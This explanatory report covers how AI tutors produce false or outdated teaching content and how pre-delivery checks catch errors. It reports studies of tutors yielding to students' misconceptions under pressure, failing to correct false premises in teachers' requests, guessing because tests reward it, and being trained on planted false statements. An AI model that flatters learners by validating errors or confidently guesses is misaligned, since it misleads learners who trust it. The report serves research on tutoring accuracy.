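# Accuracy of AI-generated tutoring content: how errors arise and how they are checked before learners see them

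## What AI tutors write and the ways it can be wrong

A tutoring system is a computer program that sets a learner tasks and helps while the learner works on them. Researchers have built such programs since the late 1960s. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn's 2006 introduction to the field, describes them as two nested loops. The outer loop picks the next task, such as an equation to solve. The inner loop runs once for each step the learner takes on that task, and may offer a hint or mark the step right or wrong. Andes, a physics tutor, colours each step green or red as soon as the student enters it and gives a hint only when the student clicks a button. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, built for high schools, does much the same but also gives an unrequested hint after two wrong steps in a row.

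Both are rule-based tutors, which judge answers using rules or solutions that experts wrote. Suppose a student divides 42.45 by 2.3, gets 18.4565 and enters x = 18.45, where correct rounding gives 18.46. If the designers foresaw that mistake, the student sees a stored message about rounding. Otherwise, the student sees a stock reply that the step is incorrect. The specific messages are as reliable as the experts who wrote them, but they cover only the mistakes those experts anticipated.

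A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. An AI tutor uses one to give a learner hints, explanations, feedback or exercises. The review *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) explains that the model can write a hint directly from the problem and the student's current attempt, without needing a stored solution or records of earlier students.

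In practice, the software around the model usually supplies more than that. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy. When a student working on an exercise sends a message, the software screens it and passes it to a component that can run calculations in the programming language Python. The software then adds that component's findings to the model's instructions, which already contain the question and the correct answer, before the model writes its reply. If the student brings a mathematics problem from elsewhere, there is no stored answer, so another model solves it first and the tutor works from that solution.

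Many tutors also use retrieval, in which the software searches a chosen collection, such as a course textbook, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. *ALIVE* (2025), a system for answering questions during recorded lectures, finds passages in the lecture transcript in under a tenth of a second. Students who used the programming tutor in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) particularly liked that its explanations drew on their own course materials. The model still writes the answer, though, and it can misuse the passages.

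### Content written in advance and live replies

An AI tutor can write exercises, lesson plans and stored hints before the learner needs them, so a teacher can have time to read them, correct them and discard some. A live reply answers something the learner has just typed, so any check before the learner sees it has to finish in seconds.

In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), AI tutors wrote lesson plans, practice problems and answer keys for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate-school admissions test. The models based these materials on each student's mistakes on a pre-test, then taught by typed chat for an hour. In a separate study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 pairwise comparisons of such plans and problems. Nobody could have reviewed the chat that closely as it happened, because the typical reply took between 1.9 and 31 seconds, depending on the model.

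*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared tutoring content written in advance with content written on the spot. Some participants read pre-written explanations of the problems. Others also received two or three sentences from a model about their own error, or entered a chat of up to eight tutor replies. No human reviewed the chat messages. A comment on a learner's own mistake is valuable because nobody could have written it beforehand, but that also means nobody could have proofread it.

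Checking also adds a delay that learners notice. Some students in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* complained that slow replies interrupted their learning. The system in *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) avoids the wait by showing the reply word by word as the model produces it, so the whole reply can't be checked before the student starts reading. Across twelve AI tutors, Northcutt and colleagues found that faster ones drew more messages from students, though the tutors also differed in many other ways. A live experiment at Khan Academy is somewhat better evidence. When Udeshi and colleagues instructed the calculating component to keep its findings short, the time to a complete reply fell by about a third and conversations grew about 5% longer.

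Some designs split the checking between an educator and a large language model (LLM). *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* (2026) proposes that the educator approve the activity and the response rules in advance, and that an LLM judge then test each draft against six checks. An LLM judge is a model that grades or rejects text, often text from another model.

### Five kinds of error

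The simplest kind of error is the false fact. A biology tutor tells a student that mitosis produces four cells, when it produces two. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives this example in its codebook, which classifies the failures of chatbots that teachers had configured themselves. False facts include many hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the material the model received. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined all the feedback that GPT-4 gave on a statistics mock exam in Munich in January 2024. In one harmless hallucination, the feedback on a question about a table of dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fishes. The model is long out of date, but the exam still illustrates well the kinds of errors that can occur.

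A wrong solution step is an error in a calculation or derivation, such as giving the derivative of x³ as 3x instead of 3x². The most frequent error in Munich was of this kind. One question required the quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the data) of a newly introduced table, but 34 pieces of feedback were based on an earlier table.

An outdated statement is one that used to be true. For example, a tutor might say that NATO has 30 members, which was correct until Finland joined in April 2023. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text contains little or nothing.

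A tutor misdiagnoses a learner's work when it misses a mistake or finds one that isn't there. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the tutor praises a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54 and rejects another student's valid proof because it differs from the model answer. The Munich exam had real cases of the second error. Ten answers correctly stated that each extra euro of household income went with 0.3021 euros of extra holiday spending, but the feedback marked them wrong, probably because the stored solution was "30 cents". Khan Academy's measure of "math error" counts both kinds of misdiagnosis along with the tutor's own mathematical mistakes, so a single published rate can cover different faults.

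The last kind of error is agreement with a learner's mistake. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, give a transcript in which a student claims that x² = 9 has the solution x = 3. The tutor begins to correct this, since −3 is also a solution, but concedes that x = 3 is correct when the student appeals to a convention from complex analysis. The tutor also gives way in two other transcripts, one where the student cites class notes on the minimum wage and one where the student admits to feeling stupid and asks for reassurance about what cells do with oxygen. Unlike in an ordinary missed error, the tutor had already produced the correction, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for dropping it. Kasneci and Kasneci count a reply as a failure only if it endorses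 or substantially blurs a misconception after the student has pressed for agreement. They do not count warmth, caution or deference to a course's conventions.

Checkers need different evidence to catch each kind of error. They can find a false fact with a textbook and a wrong step with an algebra program, but an outdated statement can match a textbook of the same age. To catch a misdiagnosis, they need the student's work. To see that the tutor gave in to the student, they need the earlier part of the conversation, since the final reply may look reasonable by itself.

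Some content is also hard to classify as right or wrong. VanLehn treated "incorrect" as relative to what a course is trying to teach. He gave the example of Sherlock, a tutor for repairing aircraft electronics. Instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which repair steps were correct, because they valued time and spare parts differently. Herklotz and colleagues defined errors broadly, flagging anything likely to confuse a first-semester student, including 14 pieces of feedback on the chi-squared statistic that displayed one valid formula while explaining a different valid method. A narrower definition might not have counted these as errors, so any comparison of error rates between studies has to account for how each study defines an error.

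### Accurate replies that teach badly

Accuracy is only part of good tutoring. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) say that a reply to a mistaken solution should be factually correct, recognise that there is a mistake, address the misconception behind it, hold back the final answer, and be clear. A reply can be factually correct and still fail on the other criteria. In two examples from Liu and colleagues, one student pastes in a problem and gets a full, correct solution, which leaves nothing to attempt, and another asks what a variable is and gets 600 words containing six new terms. Liu and colleagues found that skipping a step the teacher had required was more than five times as common in the chatbots' replies as incorrect content.

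A tutor can also avoid errors by making few claims. Petukhova and colleagues tested an earlier tutoring model, SocraticLM, and judged about half its replies factually correct. They attribute this partly to the model often asking generic follow-up questions, which contain little that could be false.

Sometimes a tool meant to improve accuracy makes the teaching worse. Khanmigo's calculating component used to send the tutor general guidance along with its analysis of the student's steps. When Udeshi and colleagues limited it to the mathematics, the tutor gave away final answers about 86% less often. But their measure of students' active thinking also fell by 18%, apparently because more students kept asking for the answer.

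### A check as a filter

A pre-delivery check is any test, by machine or person, that content must pass before a learner sees it. One can treat it as a filter on drafts and describe it with three numbers:

- p is the share of drafts that are wrong.
- r is the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that the check stops.
- f is the false rejection rate, the share of correct drafts that the check wrongly stops.

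Wrong drafts that get through make up p(1 − r) of all drafts, and correct drafts that get through make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The residual error rate, meaning the share of delivered items that are still wrong, is therefore:

residual error rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong (p), and the check stops 80% of the wrong drafts (r) and 10% of the correct ones (f). These values are illustrative. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, and the check stops 80 of them and passes 20. Of the 900 correct drafts, it stops 90 and passes 810. Learners receive 830 drafts, 20 of which (2.4%) are wrong. The check rejects 170 drafts, or 17%, and more than half of those are correct.

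As models improve, false rejections make up a larger share of all rejections. If only 2% of drafts are wrong and the check is unchanged, the residual error rate drops to about 0.5%, but the check still rejects 114 drafts in 1,000, and 98 of those are correct. A check that rejects right and wrong drafts at the same rate (r = f) does not change the error rate.

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that returns poor feedback to the tutor model for another attempt. If each new draft is as likely to be wrong as the last, and the check works equally well on it, the residual error rate in the first example stays at 2.4% and each delivered item takes 1.2 drafts on average. The extra drafts hardly matter for an exercise, but in a live chat they would make some learners wait noticeably longer.

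Real values of r and f come from comparing a check's results with human judgements. The LLM judge that Khan Academy uses to track mathematical errors misses 41% of them and wrongly flags 5% of accurate messages. If it were used as a filter and p were still the illustrative 10%, about 4.6% of delivered messages would be wrong. The formula also uses one catch rate for all errors, which hides differences between types of error. A check that is excellent at catching arithmetic mistakes may be nearly useless when a tutor accepts a confident student's wrong answer.

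### Four views on what should stand between model and learner

People who build and study AI tutors disagree about how much of this filtering is worthwhile and who should do it. Some want to use expert-written rules and materials to determine what is correct, with the model dolittle more than putting the result into words. Others would let the model write freely and rely on automatic checks, such as calculation software and LLM judges, to stop bad drafts. A third group wants a teacher or another expert to approve content before any learner sees it. One can also argue against any prior check, on the grounds that tutors are now accurate enough, and delay harmful enough, that learners do better with an immediate answer. Much of the disagreement is about how often tutors are wrong, how the errors affect learners, and how many of them a reviewer would miss.

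## How training produces false teaching content

Developers build the language model behind an AI tutor in two stages, and wrong explanations can start at either one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the base model using example answers, graded tasks and people's preferences between replies, until it answers questions and follows instructions.

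### Errors from text that contains none

False web pages can cause errors, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model that predicts text well will generally produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. To predict well, the model must give some probability to sentences it has never seen, since most new text consists of them. Many plausible new sentences are false, and nothing in the training text marks them as false.

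The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones of the kind found in the training text and half plausible false ones picked at random. To sort the pile, call a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, and call it false otherwise. If V is the number of true statements, then:

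share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap between the share of real text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. It tends to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large gap could predict text better by scaling the probabilities of text above the threshold up or down. V/E is small when there are far more incorrect answers than correct ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones.

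Both kinds of sorting mistake imply false output. A false statement above the threshold is one the model generates fairly often. If much of the real text lies below the threshold, so does much of the model's output, because δ is small. There are too few true statements to account for that low-probability output, so most of it must be false. A base model therefore makes errors on any subject where its probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones.

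Some facts follow no pattern and can only be learned by reading them. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The exact bound subtracts δ and two small corrections, which are 2/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each birthday, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the bound falls from 20% to about 19%.

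Most of what schools teach is far more common than this. Many pages explain that mitosis yields two cells, and large models seldom get such common facts wrong. The bound matters more for the details a tutor adds to make a lesson specific, such as the year of a local strike or the title of a book to read next. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

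A model cannot work out a person's birthday if the date was missing from its training data, but it can learn the rules of arithmetic, so wrong solution steps need a different explanation. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the model being a poor fit for the task. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably gets the correct answer, 1. Better models can remove errors of this kind.

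The theorem applies to base models, and even for them it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be very bad at predicting text, the task pretraining optimises.

### When the training text contradicts itself

Real training text contains many errors, even apart from statements that have become outdated since the model's knowledge cutoff. Kalai and colleagues expect these errors to push models' error rates above their bound. But different pages often give right and wrong answers to the same question, which leaves open which answer a model learns.

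In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the training text, while in the other a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions for a given type of problem. Both versions had the same topic, format and balance of right and wrong solutions.

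Measuring a preference for the correct solution turned out to be tricky. The usual method compares the correct solution with one wrong one and counts how often the model finds the correct one more probable. Suppose that errors can take ten equally common forms. A model that simply copies the frequencies in its training text gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one, so it wins every comparison without preferring the truth at all. Krestnikov instead added up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

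share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

On this measure, a model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%. A model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The second figure is below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and it was 49.3% among solutions of equal length. So the models favoured correct solutions only when the errors were random, and then only modestly. The usual pairwise method gave 87.4% for random errors, which greatly exaggerates the effect.

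Krestnikov first explained the difference by compression. A consistent false rule takes about as little space to store as the correct one, while random errors have to be memorised one at a time, so a model that compresses its text should favour the truth only against random errors. Two experiments meant to confirm this failed under the new measure. Mixing two false rules instead of using one raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share stayed at about 48%. Lengthening a single false rule to as many as 64 constants should have made it easier to reject, but the correct solution's share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the motivation for the work.

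Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov let one visible digit of the problem determine which wrong answer appeared. The correct solution's share dropped to between 43% and 45%, though it still outweighed the particular wrong answer chosen for the text. The original contrast also held at these sizes, with the correct solution's share at 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent rule. Krestnikov cannot explain why the correct solution's share was 55.6% against the shortest rule in the 64-constant experiment, which was also a single consistent error.

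Small models are useful here because the experimenter controls all their training data, which nobody can do with a web-scale model. Experiments with them can show that learning to predict text does not by itself favour truth over a well-organised falsehood. Krestnikov makes no claim about how often commercial tutors repeat such falsehoods, which these experiments cannot measure.

With that caution, mistakes in copying numbers are much like Krestnikov's random errors, because they differ from page to page. The belief that heavier objects fall faster resembles the consistent rule, because it is wrong in the same way wherever it appears. Repeating such a misconception would make the problem worse, since Krestnikov's models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20. The balance on the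 web is better than this for most school subjects, because correct accounts are common and many pages mention a misconception to refute it.

### False documents in larger models

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight existing models, with up to 48 billion parameters, on text that included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 such statements per country, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. This is weak evidence of how a few bad web pages would affect a model, because the training included so many false statements about facts the models had presumably learned correctly.

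To test how a model uses the fact, Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule picks a capital from eight cards, based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Training on the false capital raised the rate at which the rule picked it by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. In some cases, a model still favoured the true capital when asked directly, but its answers in the game led to the false one. A quiz on isolated facts is therefore a weak guide to how a tutor will use those facts in an explanation.

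Their second experiment used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. In a follow-up, passages that described 24 "arrests for arson" taught the false story almost as well as passages with the inflated number. A reviewer who checks figures against a source could miss this error, because the figure can match the source while the description of it is wrong.

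Later correction did not always undo the effect of false training statements. In one set of runs, further training on true statements restored the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from chance. Models that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4% after the same correction. However, when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, which is closer to conditions on the web, corrected models scored 82.7%.

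### Filters for "educational" text

Developers try to remove bad pages before training. For FineWeb-Edu, a well-known filtered collection, a language model scored web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller program learned to imitate the scores from 450,000 examples (*EngGPT2*, 2026). Keeping pages that score 3 or more leaves 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Models trained on such text do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

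It is less clear that the filter selects for truth. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass. A confident, well-organised page that teaches a misconception already has that style, so it may pass too.

In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) scored factual accuracy separately from qualities such as engagement and clear structure. Across 322 million documents, none of their six scores correlated above 0.33 with FineWeb-Edu's educational score. These correlations somewhat understate the link because all the documents had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, and correlations shrink when low scorers are missing. Even so, among pages that pass the filter, the educational score is a poor guide to accuracy.

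Scoring accuracy directly is better in principle, but the score is only as reliable as the judge. Garrod and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read pairs of short excerpts and choose the more accurate one, then trained a smaller model to predict its choices. Any misconception that GPT-4.1-mini shares would go uncaught. *Gaperon* (2025), a project that built French and English models, also included factual reliability and credible sources among its criteria, but combined them into a single quality label.

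There is also little evidence yet that accuracy filters make the resulting model more accurate. Garrod and colleagues, in single training runs, raised average benchmark scores from 38.1% to 39.0% by keeping only text above the median for accuracy, engagement and structure. A mixture with a looser accuracy threshold and a stricter structure threshold scored 39.6%.

### Misconceptions in finished models

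TruthfulQA, a set of questions published by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2022, showed that the models of the time repeated common human falsehoods. *DISCO* (2025) gives an example in which models asked which company makes the objectively best razor often answered "Gillette", probably because their training text contained advertising slogans. Models soon got better at direct questions of this sort. *Truth Forest* (2023) prints replies in which LLaMA 2-Chat, now a very old model, correctly rejects the idea that people learn faster in their preferred "learning style".

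Studies comparing language models with people have reached different results. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that models were less likely than people to believe 50 myths, although the wording of the prompt could sway the models' answers. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) found the reverse for autism, where GPT-4, Claude and Gemini endorsed more misconceptions than 178 Spanish participants did. The topic evidently matters as well as the wording.

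In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 20 myths about the brain and learning. When asked whether a statement was correct, the models were wrong 26% to 27% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for people in most earlier studies. When the researchers rewrote each myth as a request from a teacher, for example for resource ideas for "my visual learners", the models failed to point out the misconception in 51% to 66% of replies. Asking for an answer based on scientific evidence helped only a little, but asking the models to correct unsupported assumptions lowered the failure rate to between 14% and 24%.

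Since one added sentence made such a difference, most of these failures cannot be explained by ignorance, because the models could identify the myth but did not mention it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern has persisted. Chen and colleagues (2026), cited by Tian and Rizoiu, found that models can fail to correct a false premise when it is part of a routine task, even when they correct it in isolation. This is a problem for lesson planning, where a teacher's request for materials may contain the misconception. For example, a model asked for a worksheet for visual learners may produce a well-made one without correcting the premise.

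### Rewards for guessing and for agreeing

Post-training removes many of the errors left by pretraining, including some common misconceptions, but it can also add problems. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth may give some. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and should abstain. Their argument is about incentives, and it remains uncertain how much of the guessing by current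 tutors comes from such grading.

In preference training, a part of post-training, people or another model compare replies, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. If raters like being agreed with, the model learns to agree. Kasneci and Kasneci cite the example of an overly agreeable GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to the public and later withdrew.

Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, measures how often a tutor gives way. It contains 360 misconceptions from six subjects, written by one language model and screened by another. In each test dialogue, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses for agreement, and the tutor replies again. Only the last reply counts. Combining three kinds of pressure with three levels of student confidence gives 3,240 dialogues, of which Kasneci and Kasneci used 2,268 for the main results. Both models they tested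 gave way in about 14% of replies, but under different kinds of pressure:

| What the student does | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invokes advanced ideas that don't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cites notes, a textbook or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Some combinations of model, subject and student behavior had much higher failure rates than these averages. Claude gave way in 30.2% of chemistry dialogues where the student used out-of-place jargon, and GPT-5.2 gave way in 28.6% of economics dialogues where the student asked for reassurance. The models did not generally agree more with more assertive students. When students used jargon, Claude failed most often, at 27.0%, with those who sounded unsure.

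The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, partly because the two models used as judges often disagreed and the authors had to settle those cases themselves. The benchmark also has no condition in which the student repeats the claim without any pressure, so some failures may be ordinary mistakes that the tutor would have made anyway. It does not compare models before and after preference training, so it shows the behaviour but does not establish that preference training causes it.

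One of three objections that Kasneci and Kasneci discuss is that excessive agreement is a product quality problem rather than a safety issue, and that existing accuracy tests already cover it. They reply that learners trust tutors and rarely check what they are told, so validating a misconception can do lasting harm, though they acknowledge that they have not shown this harm. The testing seems more important than the label, and they have the better case on testing because a test of isolated facts would miss a tutor that can answer correctly but changes its answer under pressure.

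Another objection is that a tutor should often defer to the teacher's conventions, and a third is that blunt correction can discourage a learner. The EduFrameTrap paper accepts both points and defines failure narrowly to allow for them. This definition addresses discouragement fairly well, but it addresses deference less well because the student in EduFrameTrap is always wrong. A tutor that rejected every appeal to class notes would get a perfect score, even though real students sometimes quote their notes correctly.

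*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested the effect of both correct and incorrect suggestions from students. Arvin gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, either plain or with a remark such as "Is it" followed by one of the options. For GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, mentioning a wrong option cut accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the correct one raised it by nearly as much. Giving some weight to a student's suggestion is reasonable when the model is unsure, but some shifts were extreme. On one question, the probability GPT-4.1-nano assigned to the correct answer fell from 63.7% to 1% when the student suggested a different one.

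This pattern favours students who already know the answer. It was weaker in the larger models. In 18.8% of cases, GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for the older GPT-4o. Arvin notes that OpenAI sometimes gave people without a subscription its smaller models, so students using the free service may have used a model more likely to agree with them.

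## Why models teach outdated material

A model can teach outdated material even if its training had no faults. For example, a model that learned that NATO has 30 members has been wrong since Finland joined. How often a tutor makes this kind of mistake depends mostly on how quickly its subject changes and on whether the model uses newer material when the software supplies it.

### Knowledge cutoffs

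Developers stop collecting training text months before they release a model, because training and testing take time. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4, which it released that May. The gap keeps growing as long as tutors use the model. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) lists cutoffs of April 2025 for Claude Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4, so these models were 15 and 11 months behind when the study appeared in July 2026.

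A developer's stated cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, is only a rough guide to what the model has learned. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, chosen so that nobody could have reliably predicted the answers. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical method to find dates at which a model's scores suddenly dropped. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, which is consistent with its developer's stated cutoff of November 2024. But when the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI gives a date in mid-2024, but the scores dropped in September 2023 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Asking an AI tutor for its cutoff is therefore not a reliable way for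 a learner to find out how up to date it is.

Some models appeared to have several partial cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training text ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a more limited selection. But 11 of the 35 models they tested, from nine developers, have a drop in scores between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting text in the same week. A shared source of web text, or a change in the difficulty of the questions, seems more likely. If the cause was shared web text, a model may still know noticeably less about the last two years before its stated cutoff than about earlier ones.

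After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95.1% of the questions, compared with 32.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 12.6% for the small model Gemma 3-4B. Refusals are useful when a learner asks about a recent event. They are less likely when a learner asks how many members NATO has, because the model learned an answer from its training text and the question has no date to suggest the answer has changed.

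### Old and new text in the same model

A model can also give outdated answers about changes that happened before its cutoff. Suppose people publish 100 pages a month about a function in a programming library, and the library's developers replace the function three months before the cutoff. After five years of collection, the training text contains 5,700 pages about the old function and 300 about the new one. Consistent with this example, Kuhar and colleagues, cited in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), found that accuracy fell for recently released library versions with little training text. Recent web collections also contain copies of much older pages. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Pęzik and colleagues, found that these copies can make a model's effective cutoff earlier than its stated one.

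Old pages also tend to agree with each other, since they were all correct when they were written. They are similar in this way to the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments, which small models learned about as readily as the truth.

Old text doesn't always outnumber new text. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched public code for 145 outdated Python functions and their replacements. They found 19,103 pieces of code using the replacements and 9,022 using the old functions. The models they tested still often used the old functions, so the balance of old and new training text cannot fully explain why models produce outdated code.

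### Replaced functions in programming courses

Programming is a good subject for measuring outdated advice, because researchers can run the code. A library is a collection of ready-made functions, and its developers usually mark an old function as deprecated, or discouraged, some time before they remove it. The replacement can become outdated too, so a teacher may have to correct the same handout twice. In August 2019, the developers of the machine-learning library PyTorch deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq`, which they deprecated in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

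Wang and colleagues gave seven models 28,125 unfinished pieces of code from eight Python libraries to complete. When a model called either the old function or its replacement, it used the old one 25% to 38% of the time. Those cases made up only 9% to 23% of the completions, because the models usually called some other function. The figures are also out of date, since the study is from June 2024 and the largest model in it was GPT-3.5.

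The surrounding code mattered much more than the choice of model. When the unfinished code came from a program that originally used the old function, the models chose the old function in 70% to 90% of cases. When it came from a program that used the replacement, they chose the old function in only 9% to 18%. A learner who pastes in code from an old textbook is therefore especially likely to get outdated code back, even from a model that would otherwise have used the replacement.

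Different learners can also get different answers to the same question. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows five completions that one model gave for the same piece of code. One used a deprecated function, one used its replacement, and the other three solved the problem in other ways. A teacher who tried the question once could easily miss the outdated answer.

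### When the documentation conflicts with training

Giving a model the current documentation helps a good deal, but the model can still produce outdated material. It generates each word using both the patterns it learned in training and the text in its prompt, and when these conflict, it sometimes follows the old pattern.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 270 changes to Python libraries, all released after the models' cutoffs. There were 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. Eleven models had to write a short example of each change. An LLM judge decided whether each example used the change, and the researchers ran those that did. In the last condition, the model also had to reason step by step, review its own code and rewrite it if it found a mistake.

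| What the model received | Used the change | Ran, of those that used it | Used it and ran, of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Notice and full documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| Both, plus reasoning and self-review | about 95% | about 74% | 67% |

The last column pools the counts for all models, while the others average over models and types of change. The widely quoted 42.55% and 66.36% exclude examples that ignored the change, so they overstate how often the models succeeded. Self-review accounted for most of the gain in the last row, although Ashik and colleagues did not test self-review without step-by-step reasoning.

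Modified functions were the hardest. With full documentation, 58% of the examples that used such a change ran, compared with 77% for deprecated functions. This is probably because a modified function keeps its name while one argument changes, so most of the old pattern still fits. Documentation also made some results worse. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model overall, fell from 77.69% to 70.16% on modified functions when it received the documentation as well as the notice.

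Not all the failures came from outdated knowledge. Of the examples in the last condition that used the change but failed to run, 47.9% failed for unrelated reasons such as syntax errors. The models were also small or old. Ten had between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters, and all had cutoffs before December 2023.

### A histogram in SciPy

Suppose a learner asks an AI tutor how to make a histogram of exam marks with SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Older versions of SciPy included `scipy.histogram`, which sorts numbers into ranges and counts how many fall in each. A model that learned from old examples may write `scipy.histogram(marks, bins=10)`. SciPy's developers have since removed this function, so the learner's program stops with an error in a current version. The notice in Ashik and colleagues' test set directs users to `numpy.histogram`, from the NumPy library, instead.

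If the software adds that notice to the model's prompt, the model may follow it and write `numpy.histogram(marks, bins=10)`, which works. It may also ignore the notice, or load NumPy but still call the SciPy function. Ashik and colleagues saw both failures with other functions. In one case, they asked GPT-4o mini to demonstrate the new function `numpy.unique_values`, with its documentation in the prompt. The model called the older `numpy.unique` and named the result "unique_values".

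A model that follows the notice can pick the right function and still write code that fails, because the notice does not mention arguments. To get proportions instead of counts, for example, many old examples pass `normed=True`, which NumPy has replaced with `density=True`. The full documentation lists the current arguments, which helps explain why it improved the results so much.

### Newer models

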